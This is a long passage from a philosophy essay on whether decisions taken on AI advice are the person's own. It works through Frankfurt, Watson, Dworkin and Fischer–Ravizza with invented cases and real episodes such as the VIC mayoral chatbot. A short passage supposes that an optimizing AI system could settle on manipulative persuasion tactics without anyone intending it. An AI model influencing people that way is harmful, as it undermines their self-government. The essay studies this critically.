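# Whose decision is it? Endorsement, reasons-responsiveness and history-sensitive accounts of autonomy applied to AI-advised choice

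## Autonomy, advice and the question of whose decision it is

In moral philosophy, autonomy means governing oneself. A person is autonomous when her decisions and actions are her own, rather than things that merely happen to her or choices she carries out for someone else. The idea matters to medical consent, paternalism and legal responsibility, and since the 1970s philosophers have argued about what makes a decision someone's own. Advice has always complicated the question, because people rarely make important decisions without it. AI systems that can advise one person on nearly everything make the question harder to ignore.

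In an invented case, Ruth manages a warehouse and asks an AI system about a job offer from a rival firm. The system accurately compares the pay, pension and commute, correctly mentions that the rival lost a large contract in the spring, and recommends that she accept. She reads the answer over lunch and accepts the job that afternoon. She has settled almost everything that year in the same way, including her flat, her knee operation and what to write to her brother. Nobody lied to her or pressured her. Ruth is the principal, the person who receives the advice and formally makes the decision, and the AI system is the adviser. The question is whether the decision is hers.

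On an endorsement account, a decision belongs to a person if her higher-order attitudes, values or plans support the motive for it. A higher-order attitude is an attitude about one's own desires, such as wanting one desire to prevail over another. Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known theory of this kind. Ruth is glad to be someone who takes good advice, so on this account the decision is hers. It would not be hers if she hated the habit and could not break it.

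On a reasons-responsiveness account, whether a decision is a person's own depends on whether the process that produced it would have recognized and acted on reasons to decide otherwise. Suppose the new job meant night shifts, and Ruth had never told the system that she looks after her father in the evenings. If she would have noticed the problem and acted on it, the decision looks like hers, but if she would still have accepted over lunch, that is doubtful. The fact that she accepted does not show which she would have done.

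On a history-sensitive account, a decision is one's own only if the desires and values behind it formed in an acceptable way, so whether this decision is Ruth's depends on how she came to trust the system. She may have checked its early answers against her own for months and found them better, or she may have slid into relying on it during a bad winter, when she was too tired to weigh anything. The verdict could differ between these two cases even if the lunch and her acceptance of the advice were the same.

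### Influences that undermine self-government and influences that feed into it

Self-government cannot require freedom from all influence. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of standing wholly outside external influence "a philosophical fantasy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy tries to distinguish influences that undermine a person's self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction, the stock examples, undermine self-government, but disagree about why.

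Ruth's case is harder than brainwashing because she clearly acted. She read, judged that she should follow the recommendation, and signed. According to the same entry, anyone who forms an intention has to treat her own judgment as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should do as someone else advises. In this formal sense Ruth has authority over everything she does, as does anyone who follows a doctor's orders. But a person can have authority without power, as when a president holds office while the army dictates which laws she approves. The puzzle about autonomy is how something similar could happen within one person, where no separate party does the dictating.

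Theories of autonomy disagree about which facts determine whether a person governs herself. Internalist theories count only her present attitudes. Endorsement accounts, which the entry calls "coherentist", are internalist because they disregard both how a person came by her attitudes and how well they fit the world. On a strict version, an addict who could not resist the drug still governs herself if she has no objection to her addiction. Externalist theories also count facts beyond her present attitudes. Defenders of reasons-responsiveness add her relation to the world, arguing that a person who cannot appreciate the reasons she has is in no position to authorise her own motives. Defenders of history-sensitive accounts add her past, arguing that if an education took away someone's ability to question her attitudes, her educators govern her through them. An internalist could settle Ruth's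 case by learning everything about her state of mind that afternoon, but an externalist would also need facts about the world or her past that Ruth herself may not know.

Each of the three positions faces an objection. A brainwasher could instill endorsements, and could even make them respond well to reasons, which suggests that present attitudes are not enough for autonomy. Yet anyone who adds a condition about history must say which histories are acceptable, and this is very difficult to do without relying on the notion of self-government that the condition was meant to explain. The entry's example against reasons-responsiveness is Othello, who would still seem to be the author of the killing even if he had been too jealous to weigh any evidence in Desdemona's favour.

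Incompatibilists believe that nobody governs herself if causes outside her control fully determine what she does. If they are right and the world is deterministic, Ruth's decision is not her own, but neither is any decision she reached unaided. Their view therefore does not help distinguish advised decisions from unadvised ones.

### Responsibility, welfare, rights and the length of a life

Moral responsibility is one of several questions easily mistaken for the question of whose decision it is. A person can govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, so she may act autonomously and not be to blame for the result. Some theories used in the autonomy debate were developed to explain something else, which adds to the confusion. Frankfurt's was a theory of freedom of the will, and Susan Wolf, whose work on freedom is also cited in the debate, said explicitly that she was not modelling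 autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. A theory that explains well when people are to blame may therefore be a poor account of when they govern themselves.

Autonomy is also separate from welfare. Even if the job turns out very well, that will not make the decision any more Ruth's. Self-government does not guarantee good choices or a wider range of options afterwards.

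The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists four meanings of autonomy that Joel Feinberg distinguished: the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. Ruth clearly has the right to decide, since no one else can accept the offer for her, but it is unclear whether she is actually governing herself. The difference matters for how people judge chatbots. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of recorded chatbot use, classes reminders such as "This is ultimately your decision to make" as preserving autonomy. Such a reminder is true of Ruth and may do her good, but it restates her right without settling whether she is governing herself.

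The same entry also distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal status of being able to speak and answer for oneself, from ideal autonomy, which few if any people may reach. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous. So if one of the three accounts sets a test so strict that a patient who trusts a competent surgeon fails it, the test is probably at fault.

Finally, questions about autonomy can concern a single decision or a whole life. The usual example is addicted smokers, many of whom run their lives well but cannot control their smoking, so they have autonomy over their lives as a whole but lack it in one activity. With heavy advice, the reverse is possible: each of Ruth's decisions might pass every test on its own, while the adviser seems to have run her year as a whole. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for governing humanlike AI, asserts,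 "Each act of delegation is small; the aggregate is a transfer of agency." This needs an argument, because many small acts of self-government might equally well add up to a large one. Some theorists would reserve the word "autonomy" for whole persons and use "freedom" for particular acts. Here "autonomy" covers both, so it has to be clear each time which is meant.

### What counts as manipulation

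The most obvious way for an adviser to take over someone's decision is to manipulate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often contrast manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Researchers disagree about how to draw that line in practice, partly because they define manipulation differently.

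Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, pictures a person as having three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones relevant to her situation; desires should follow what she believes she has most reason to do; emotions should suit the facts. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal. Lying does this, as does flooding someone with true but irrelevant facts or leaving out a fact that matters. His example of omission is a charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes on salaries. Noggle later recast the view as the Mistake Account, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as giving in to nagging against one's better judgment.

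Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence: someone intentionally and covertly steers another person's decision by exploiting weak points in how she decides. An influence is covert if she is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. They argue that open influences are different because people can usually reflect on them and take them into account when they decide. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, objects that manipulation is sometimes overt, and everyday examples support him, such as a friend who sulks openly to get her way. Susser and colleagues would reply that such a friend is trying to influence covertly and failing. This reply preserves their definition but departs somewhat from common usage.

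The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) summarises Marcia Baron's view that the fault in manipulation lies in the manipulator's character. Baron considers manipulativeness a vice of excess in how, when and for what ends one tries to influence other people. The opposite vice is withholding useful advice. On her account, it is enough that the manipulator wants to get her way and is reckless about the means, even if she doesn't plan to lead anyone astray or know that she is manipulating.

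AI systems pose a problem for every definition of manipulation that mentions intention. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the problem that conversation with such a system can influence people without any human intending it. An algorithm that tries out messages and keeps whichever ones change behaviour may settle on tactics we would call manipulative in a salesman. Jessica Pepp and colleagues allow that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense even where nobody intended it. Klenk offers another answer by defining manipulation as influence by someone who does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the target. That description could fit a careless designer, or perhaps the system itself.

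### Counsel without manipulation

Choosing one of these definitions would invite the complaint that Ruth's adviser manipulates her on one of the others. It is safer to satisfy all of them at once. Counsel is manipulation-free, in the sense that matters from here on, when it meets five conditions:

1. What the adviser asserts is true so far as the evidence goes, and it states its doubts. Honest error is possible.
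2. It gives the facts and reasons that bear on the decision, including those against its own recommendation, and it selects and orders them by how much they matter to her decision, never by how well they will move her.
3. The principal knows that the adviser is influencing her and can easily find out how it reached its recommendation.
4. It works through information and reasons. It does not nag, flatter, induce guilt or make its warmth depend on compliance.
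5. Neither the system nor the people behind it aim to exploit her, and they take care that the counsel persuades by showing her reasons.

Conditions 1 and 2 address Noggle's account, condition 3 addresses Susser and colleagues' account, condition 4 covers pressure, and condition 5 covers Baron, Klenk and the cases without intention. The influence is also pervasive if it shapes most of what a person decides, as in Ruth's case.

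The second condition is the hardest to meet, because some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, and patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than the same operation with a 10% fatality rate. The condition requires that nobody use this unavoidable framing to steer the choice. Some defenders of "nudges" (small, non-coercive changes to how a choice looks) conclude that deliberate framing is harmless, since some framing will happen anyway. The encyclopedia entry on manipulation has a good reply. People on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that does not entitle a man to shove his rival for a job out of the door. The condition also excludes much of what *Situating Vulnerability* describes as stealth influence, such as presenting one option warmly as the caring choice. Real systems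 will meet these standards unevenly, but the idealisation is still useful, because if Ruth's decision is not her own even with an adviser that meets them, manipulation cannot be the reason.

### Why the question survives

The decision may not be Ruth's even if nobody manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy divides self-rule into independence from manipulation by others and the capacity to rule oneself. The five conditions secure only the first, because they apply to the adviser and not to what happens in Ruth. Depression, fatigue and addiction can all undermine self-government without any manipulation.

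The argument that open influence is harmless has the same gap. People can usually reflect on an open influence and account for it, and so can Ruth. But she may not do so on an ordinary Tuesday after thirty other recommendations, and the argument doesn't settle whether an ability she doesn't use is enough.

A standard manipulation tactic is to make someone doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on the manipulator's. An honest adviser can make her just as reliant by being right more often than she is, even though her doubt is then accurate and the adviser has not moved her beliefs, desires or emotions away from their ideals. She may come to defer to the adviser, which means adopting the adviser's judgment about what to do because it is the adviser's, without settling the question for herself.

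Sarah Buss argues that a person can also be manipulated without losing autonomy, because a manipulator typically needs his target to make her own choice and so does not take the choice away. Her critics answer that someone acting on false information is less able to reach the ends she set herself, which is a loss of autonomy of some sort. If Buss is right, even proof that the adviser had manipulated Ruth would not show that the decision was somebody else's.

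Deference does not settle the matter against Ruth either. *AI as IA* (2025), a discussion of AI as an aid to human thinking, describes a man who leaves most of his investment decisions to a trusted financial adviser, human or artificial, and treats this as no cause for criticism. It presents Theodore, who always takes his AI moral adviser's advice without hesitation, as a more troubling case, although the two men may defer to the same degree. The different reactions could mean that some decisions have to be one's own in a stronger sense than others, or only that people care more about some of them. Ruth's case is debatable partly because a job offer falls somewhere between an investment decision and a moral question.

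### Seven cases

Examples as rich as Ruth's are bad for testing theories because too much varies at once. A reader who thinks the decision is not Ruth's may be reacting to the trust, the speed, the accuracy of the advice or the length of the habit. Each of the next seven cases varies one of these features and holds some of the others fixed.

In the first case, a person promises in advance to do whatever an AI system says. Her endorsement is complete, but she endorses the policy of obeying rather than each particular decision. In the second, a professional approves an AI's recommendations. His approvals look the same in every version of the case, and the versions differ only in whether he would have rejected a bad recommendation. The third compares two people with the same values but different pasts, to isolate the role of history. The fourth is the deferential wife, who always yields to another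 person's judgment. Her example predates chatbots and involves no machine, so it helps show how much of the problem is about deference and how much is about machines.

The remaining cases are closer to actual use. In records of people using chatbots for personal decisions and messages, what they hand over ranges from the choice itself to the words that carry it out. These records are messier than thought experiments because nobody controlled the conditions. Persuasion experiments bear on the second condition above because they keep the statements accurate and vary which ones people see. In the last case, a personal AI adviser counsels someone honestly for years, until it has partly shaped the values she would use to judge its advice.

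## A promise to do whatever the AI says

Someone who promises to do whatever an AI system says accepts its influence in advance and without limit. If endorsement makes a decision one's own, the decisions she makes on its advice should be among those most clearly her own. Most people would probably say the opposite. Two stories from 2024 come close to such a promise, though neither is a clear example.

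The Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* discusses the "Claude Boys", high-school students who supposedly carry Anthropic's chatbot Claude everywhere, ask it what to do and "live by the Claude and die by the Claude". There is no good evidence that these students existed. The essay traces them to a humorous post on X in late 2024. The wording of that post closely follows an older joke from July 2023, when a Reddit user who claimed to be a teacher complained about "coin boys" who settled everything by flipping a quarter. Sportskeeda's *What is the viral 'coin boys' story on Reddit* retells his account of a boy who flipped tails, refused to do an assignment and got a zero. Know Your Meme's *"Coin Boys" Story* (2023) calls the tale a likely fabrication, since the same user had recently claimed to work in a retirement-centre kitchen and to be a high-school student himself.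 The Cosmos Institute reports that hundreds of people online adopted the Claude maxim and made websites such as claudeboys.ai, but it does not establish that any of them obeyed the chatbot on anything important.

In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, a city of just under 65,000 people, and promised voters that a chatbot would govern. He had built the chatbot himself on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. Miller would be its "meat avatar", according to *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024). VIC would make the political decisions, including which legislation to sign or veto, according to NewsNation's *AI chatbot on Wyoming ballot loses mayoral election*. Miller would cut ribbons, kiss babies and sign the papers that made VIC's policies official, according to StateScoop, which also described him as the first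 candidate to put a chatbot on a ballot.

The ballot named only Miller. Before the vote, the county clerk, Debra Lee (2024), said that no AI candidate was running and that Wyoming law allows only qualified electors to stand. OpenAI shut down Miller's account during the campaign, according to Fox News' *Wyoming mayor's race sees AI candidate curveball*. Miller never had to keep his promise, because he lost the primary on August 20 with 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286 and won the general election in November, according to Ballotpedia's *Victor Miller*.

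Neither story includes a decision that hurts, so this invented case adds one. Joan, a school secretary, resolves on New Year's Day to do whatever an AI system recommends on any question she puts to it. The system meets the five conditions for manipulation-free counsel. Joan thinks her own judgment is poor, especially about money, and she is pleased with the resolution. In March she asks about a debt, and the system recommends selling the small boat her father left her. She would rather keep it, but she sells it.

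### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

Frankfurt set out his theory in a 1971 article, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as keep a boat or sell it. Several may compete, and Frankfurt uses "will" for the one that moves a person to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be without, some first-order desire. Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving so that he can understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug. A second-order volition is a second-order desire for a certain first-order desire to be the one that moves the person to act.

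Frankfurt thought that second-order volitions distinguish persons from other creatures. He called agents without them wantons, and included animals, small children and some adults. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he sides with the desire to abstain. When the craving wins, he can sensibly say that a force other than his own moved him, although the craving was in his own head. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. His will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it, yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and of his own free will and may be responsible for taking it.

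Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, finds two standards in these verdicts. Under the stricter standard, a person's will is free only if she could have made some other desire her will. The weaker standard is met if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. Frankfurt reserved the phrase "freedom of the will" for the stricter standard in 1971, but Rostbøll thinks his later work drops that standard in favour of the weaker one.

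Joan has no desire to sell the boat for its own sake. She sells because she wants to do what the system recommends, and it has recommended selling. She also wants that desire to beat her wish to keep the boat, since that is what she resolved on New Year's Day. Her will and her second-order volition match, so on the weaker standard she sells of her own free will. The stricter standard also requires that she could have kept the boat, and in March she probably could have. If by December she cannot bring herself to act without a recommendation, and is still glad of that, she has become the willing addict.

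With small changes to the story, Joan would resemble one of the other two addicts. If she had come to hate the resolution and complied only out of dread, she would be selling the boat against her will. She might instead never have cared whether obedience or attachment moved her, and obey only because that desire happened to be stronger that day. In all these cases, an observer would see only that Joan asked a question, got an answer and advertised the boat.

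Coin boys, if any existed, would also pass Frankfurt's test. A boy who wholeheartedly wants the coin to decide has the will he wants, just as a sincere Claude Boy does, even though a coin carries no information about homework. A defender of the test can accept this, because a silly policy can still be one's own. But the result is awkward in Joan's case, because the system's accuracy, her best reason for the policy, plays no part in making the sale hers.

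### Endorsing the policy and endorsing the sale

Joan endorsed a policy, but it doesn't follow that she endorsed selling the boat. A woman may want to read whatever her book club picks without wanting to read the novel it picks in May. She endorses reading that novel only under the description "whatever the club picks", just as Joan endorsed the sale only under the description "whatever the AI says".

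She may come to favour selling once she has read the system's reasons, and then she endorses both the sale and the policy, and her endorsement of the sale doesn't depend on the promise. She may have no view about the sale. Or she may sell the boat while wishing she were the sort of daughter who would have kept it, in which case two of her second-order volitions conflict. Rostbøll explains that Frankfurt later treated this conflict as a distinct kind of inner division. The unwilling addict struggles against a desire he has disowned, whereas a person with conflicting second-order volitions is divided within herself, and no fact about her settles which side is really hers.

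Requiring a separate endorsement of every decision would be too strict. People who stick to a diet or keep a promise to a friend do many things they would not choose individually, and we still consider those acts their own. But a dieter knows in January roughly what the diet will require in March, while Joan agreed to follow whatever advice the system gave during the year. The less of that advice she could foresee, the less her endorsement of the policy supports the conclusion that she endorses the sale.

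### Values, plans and doctor's orders

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, denied that a desire gains authority by being about another desire. He thought that people deciding what to do mostly ask which course of action is worth taking, and seldom ask which of their desires to act on. He therefore replaced the hierarchy of desires with two systems, which Whittingham describes in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*. A person's valuational system contains her long-term ends and principles. Her motivational system contains her desires, whose relative strength determines what she does. She is unfree when her strongest desires conflict with her ends and principles, as when someone who cares about his family neglects them for short-term pleasures that he does not care about.

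On Watson's account, Joan's promise can lead to decisions that are her own and decisions that are not, depending on how she takes each recommendation. When the system recommends selling the boat, she may take this as evidence, reasoning that the system is usually right about money and so selling is probably best. Her own evaluation then favours selling, and the sale expresses her values. Or she may take the recommendation as an order and sell while still thinking that keeping the boat would be better. Then she acts against her values, unless she values keeping her resolution more than she values the boat.

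On Michael Bratman's account, an action is a person's own, roughly, when it fits her longer-term plans, because plans help make her one agent over time and more than a succession of mental states. In his later work, the plans that matter most are policies about what to treat as a reason when deliberating, such as a policy of giving no weight to one's wish for revenge. Joan's resolution looks like a model case of such a policy, since it gives decisive weight to one kind of consideration.

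Bratman's account suits someone who follows the system by default much better than someone who, like Joan, promises to do whatever it says. Plans hold a life together partly because the planner knows roughly what she will be doing and can arrange other things around it. Joan knows only that she will ask the system. Whether what she does in March fits with what she does in October depends on the system, and an update to its model could change her course without any change in her policy. Sensible planners also reconsider when something unexpected turns up, and Joan's promise rules that out.

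In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in the light of higher-order preferences and values. He does not require autonomous people to decide everything for themselves, since that would count loyalty and commitment as failures of autonomy. On his account, a monk or a soldier who wants a life under orders may be autonomous, and a patient who wants to be the kind of person who does whatever the doctor orders is just as autonomous as one who wants to weigh the orders himself. Robert Paul Wolff had taken the opposite view in *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970), arguing that an autonomous person may do what someone else tells him to do, but never because that person told him to.

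Joan resembles the obedient patient, and on Dworkin's account she begins the year autonomous, though she could lose her autonomy later. Dworkin came to think that a person need not identify with her motives if she is able to ask whether she does. Joan keeps this ability as long as she could hear about the boat and ask herself whether she still wants to live this way. If she takes the promise to forbid the question, and after some months it no longer occurs to her, she has lost what made the patient autonomous. Dworkin's other example of self-binding, Odysseus at the mast, is less like her case, because Odysseus foresaw one danger, chose one remedy, and knew that his crew would untie him once the Sirens were out of earshot.

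### What endorses the endorsement?

Watson also asked whether a person could be a wanton about her second-order volitions. Joan wants obedience to win, but perhaps she just began to want this one evening, as she might begin to crave something. If she needs a third-order volition to make that want hers, she will need a fourth to make the third hers. Course notes on the article from Pomona College ask why the series should stop at the second order. Frankfurt had written that a "decisive" commitment ends the series because it "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson replied that calling a commitment decisive in this sense only means refusing to go any higher, which is arbitrary.

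In *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt answered by comparing commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures and checked the result could go on checking forever, but stopping is not arbitrary if she has no doubt left and believes that further accurate checks would give the same answer. Frankfurt calls a commitment decisive when a person makes it in this way, without reservation.

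The comparison fits many commitments, but it fits Joan's poorly. Every check of a sum covers the same figures, whereas each recommendation gives her something new to consider. This month's concerns the boat, and next month's might concern a friendship. On New Year's Day she does not know what the policy will require, so she has little reason to believe that no later inquiry would change her mind. She could keep her doubts away by refusing to think about them, but then she would not be committed without reservation, just as someone who refuses to recheck a sum for fear of the answer is not.

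Frankfurt gave up the emphasis on decision because a person can make a decision with which she does not identify. In *The Faintest Passion* he required that she be satisfied with the higher-order desire that endorses her motive. She is satisfied if she has no interest in making changes. This requires no further attitude, so the regress does not start again. She is wholehearted when her higher-order volitions do not conflict and she is satisfied with them. By the autumn Joan may well be wholehearted about obeying the system, asking for its answer and acting on it without inner conflict.

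Rostbøll objects that this satisfied person closely resembles the wanton. Frankfurt says that she need not think, adopt or accept anything, and the same is true of a wanton. He adds that her lack of interest in change must come from her understanding and evaluation of how things are with her, but Rostbøll cannot see how she could evaluate her condition without taking a stance, which Frankfurt says she doesn't need to do. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, adds a worry from the philosopher David Velleman that depression or boredom can also leave a person with no wish to change. Frankfurt appears ready to accept some of this. In his 2004 lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt, 2005), he treats people as consenting to their motives whether they welcome them or accept them "in weary resignation". *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*,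 a reappraisal of his work, argues that critics who want moral foundations from him often miss his aim of describing how people avoid being passive about what they care about.

The objection is especially strong in Joan's case, because a year of good advice is likely to leave her satisfied. If satisfaction is enough, then the less she thinks about such sales, the more securely the sale of the boat is her own decision. Rostbøll would ask how she came to be satisfied, and whether she is content to obey only because she can no longer do anything else. These seem like the right questions, though they bring in her past, which Frankfurt considers irrelevant.

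The lectures do place one firm limit on promises like Joan's. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting something from caring about it. Someone who cares about a thing wants to go on wanting it, and tries to revive the desire if it fades. Love, a form of caring, supplies a person's final ends, and nobody can begin or end it by an act of will alone. Joan can promise to sell whatever the system recommends selling, but she cannot promise to stop loving what she loves. A recommendation that goes against that love will leave her divided, however sincere she was on New Year's Day. If she cares about the boat as part of loving her father, the later theory casts doubt on whether the sale is hers, though the 1971 theory counted it as hers.

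### Do higher-order attitudes speak for the person?

Peeters quotes another philosopher's complaint that Frankfurt shows "glaring favouritism with respect to the higher parts of the soul". Joan's resolution is higher than her attachment to the boat only in the sense that it concerns her other desires, and it is unclear why that should make it more hers. Velleman suspects that people identify with the motives that suit their ideal picture of themselves and disown the rest. He cites Freud's patient the Rat Man, who acknowledged his love for his father but repressed his hatred, and who on Velleman's reading fell ill because he disowned it. Joan may similarly like to think of herself as a woman who follows the evidence, and dismiss her attachment to the boat as sentiment. Frankfurt replied that identifying with one desire does not require hiding the other from oneself, so Joan can know that she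 wants the boat and still side against that desire.

Whittingham would drop the ranking. On her "horizontal" account, autonomy comes in degrees and depends on how rich a view the person takes of the decision and how much she brings to it. This may explain the unease about Joan better than any fault in her volitions. The decision about the boat involves money, her father and her summers, but the only thing she considers is what the system said.

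Weakness of will creates a different difficulty. Suppose Joan reads the recommendation twice and still thinks she ought to stick to her resolution and sell the boat, but keeps it. On a strict endorsement account, she would have governed herself by selling, and keeping the boat is a lapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a weak-willed person also acts on her own authority, and people can abandon their plans or act out of character without ceasing to govern themselves. The entry describes a woman who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption but cannot recognise herself in doing so. Many readers would think she is more herself in keeping the child.

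A defender can say that endorsement accounts describe full self-government, which weak-willed people achieve only in part. The entry agrees that such people govern themselves less thoroughly. But then endorsement only separates better-governed acts from worse-governed ones, not Joan's own acts from those that are not hers. It also ranks selling the boat on the AI's instruction above keeping it out of love. Frankfurt's later view gives love its own authority, so it need not rank them that way.

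### Following advice on one's own judgment

The encyclopedia says that a person who follows advice still relies on her own judgment, if only the judgment that she should follow it. This looks like a quick defence of Joan, because it implies that she never stops judging and so never hands her decisions over.

The remark is as true of Joan in March as on New Year's Day. She has to read the recommendation, see that it falls under her resolution, work out what it involves and judge that the resolution still stands. Miller would have been in the same position if he had won, since VIC's policies would have needed his signature, which he could have refused on any day. But the remark is also true of a bank clerk who hands over cash at gunpoint, because she too judges that she had better comply. It is true of every intentional action, so it can't be used to distinguish self-government from mere action,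 and the entry does not offer it for that purpose.

It does establish that Joan takes part in each decision, so long as she carries out the recommendations herself. If she gives the system her passwords and lets it sell her things, she makes only one judgment, on New Year's Day. The system may then sell the boat before she has formed any view about selling it.

The Cosmos Institute objects to how long such promises last. Its essay considers the argument that people neglect large numbers, reason poorly about morality, fail to coordinate and do not even satisfy their own preferences, so a system that does better has a claim to their deference. It replies that a person develops by choosing and making mistakes, and that someone who lets an external system judge for her may become alienated from the practice of governing herself, even if she endorses the system's standpoint. This could be true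 of Joan's life even if the sale was her own decision. The essay also argues that if a system shapes people's preferences while claiming to satisfy them, reported satisfaction is poor evidence that they are doing well. The same doubt applies to reported endorsement, and endorsement is the only attitude an endorsement account can appeal to.

Joan's promise bound only herself, but if Miller had won, VIC would have made decisions for everyone in Cheyenne. In that election, 327 people voted for government by chatbot and 10,709 voted for someone else. On an endorsement account, VIC's decisions would be Miller's own if he stood behind them, but that would not make them the decisions of the people who had voted against him.

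## A professional who approves an AI's recommendations

Joan chose to obey an AI system and could say whether she was glad of it. Many people who follow an AI system at work made no such choice. The software came with the job, they sign what it proposes, and they may have no attitude to the arrangement. We therefore learn little by asking whether they endorse it. It is more useful to ask whether they would have decided differently if there had been good reason to.

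Owen, a hypothetical credit officer at a small bank, uses a decision-support system that reads each loan application before he does and marks it "approve" or "refuse". Last year he handled 500 files and followed the recommendation in 493. This morning the system recommends lending £40,000 to a bakery, and he approves the loan in under a minute. His record doesn't show whether such decisions are his, because a careful officer with an excellent system would agree with it nearly every time, and so would an officer who had stopped reading the files.

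### Competence and values within one job

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, examine how such systems affect the domain-specific autonomy of the professionals who use them, meaning their self-government within one area of skill. Owen could lose this autonomy in lending and still run the rest of his life. Domain-specific autonomy has two components. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the area, such as telling a sound business from a shaky one. Authentic value-formation is the capacity to form values and preferences about the work that are one's own, such as a view on how much risk a bank should take with a new borrower.

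An AI system can weaken a user's competence while he is using it, because it gives little sign when it fails. Radiologists learn how MRI scans go wrong, so they can see when a patient has stopped holding his breath and pause the scan. A mistaken AI recommendation usually looks like a correct one, so the user cannot tell when to stop relying on the system and start checking it. Buijsman and colleagues trace this loss of competence to weakened metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Owen may feel as sure of his bad approvals as of his good ones.

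Competence can also fade over the years. In a 2023 study by Wessel, financial professionals reported that as they relied more on such systems, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. Other studies found that doctors lost confidence in their own diagnoses, and that auditors who had mostly worked with audit software did audit tasks worse than equally experienced colleagues. Students who reviewed each other's work with AI prompts gave concrete and relevant suggestions, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the prompts were gone. Buijsman and colleagues concede that this study did not look at long-term effects, so it is better evidence of dependence than of lost skill. They also accept that some losses are harmless, since a programmer who can no longer write code unaided may write better code with an assistant. They worry more about people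 losing judgment or control over their values. They require at least that a person could become aware of a change in her values, because she cannot assess a change she cannot notice.

Owen might have kept all his skill and still approved the bakery without using it, so judging that one approval requires an account of how he reached it.

### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave the best-known account of this kind in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They distinguish two kinds of control, which *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) illustrates with a car. Fischer steers to the right, and the car goes right. If he could also have steered left, he has regulative control, the power to do otherwise. Suppose instead that the steering is faulty, and the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. He never finds out, because he wants to go right. He still guides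 the car, so he has what Fischer calls guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. On their view, if the bank had secretly rigged its software to approve the bakery whatever Owen clicked, that alone would not stop the decision from being his.

As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) set out in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, a person has guidance control of an action if and only if it issues from her own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer uses "mechanism" to mean roughly the way the action came about. To test a mechanism, one holds it fixed, imagines other situations in which there is sufficient reason to do something else, and considers what the person would do. Reasons-responsiveness involves two capacities. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the capacity to turn them into choices and actions.

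Fischer and Ravizza considered three grades of responsiveness:

- **Strong:** if there were sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise it and act on it. This is too strict. A man who takes a third drink, knowing that he has to drive, fails the test, and he is plainly responsible.
- **Weak:** there is at least one possible situation in which the person would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This is too lax, because someone who responded only to a single bizarre reason would pass.
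- **Moderate:** the person is regularly receptive to reasons and at least weakly reactive to them. Fischer and Ravizza settled on this grade.

Todd and Tognazzini explain "regularly" with a concert ticket. Suppose you buy one for $50. You would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy it, but you would not have seen $6 million as one. Unless some story makes sense of this, you are not responsible for buying the ticket, even at $50. The reasons a person would recognise must form a pattern that an outside observer could understand and that is at least minimally grounded in reality.

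Fischer and Ravizza require a mechanism to react to a reason to do otherwise in only one case, because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to all of them. Many critics reject this. Alfred Mele contends that the condition is inadequate, and *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) takes up his objection. Fischer has since argued that the rest of the theory can survive without the claim that reactivity is all of a piece.

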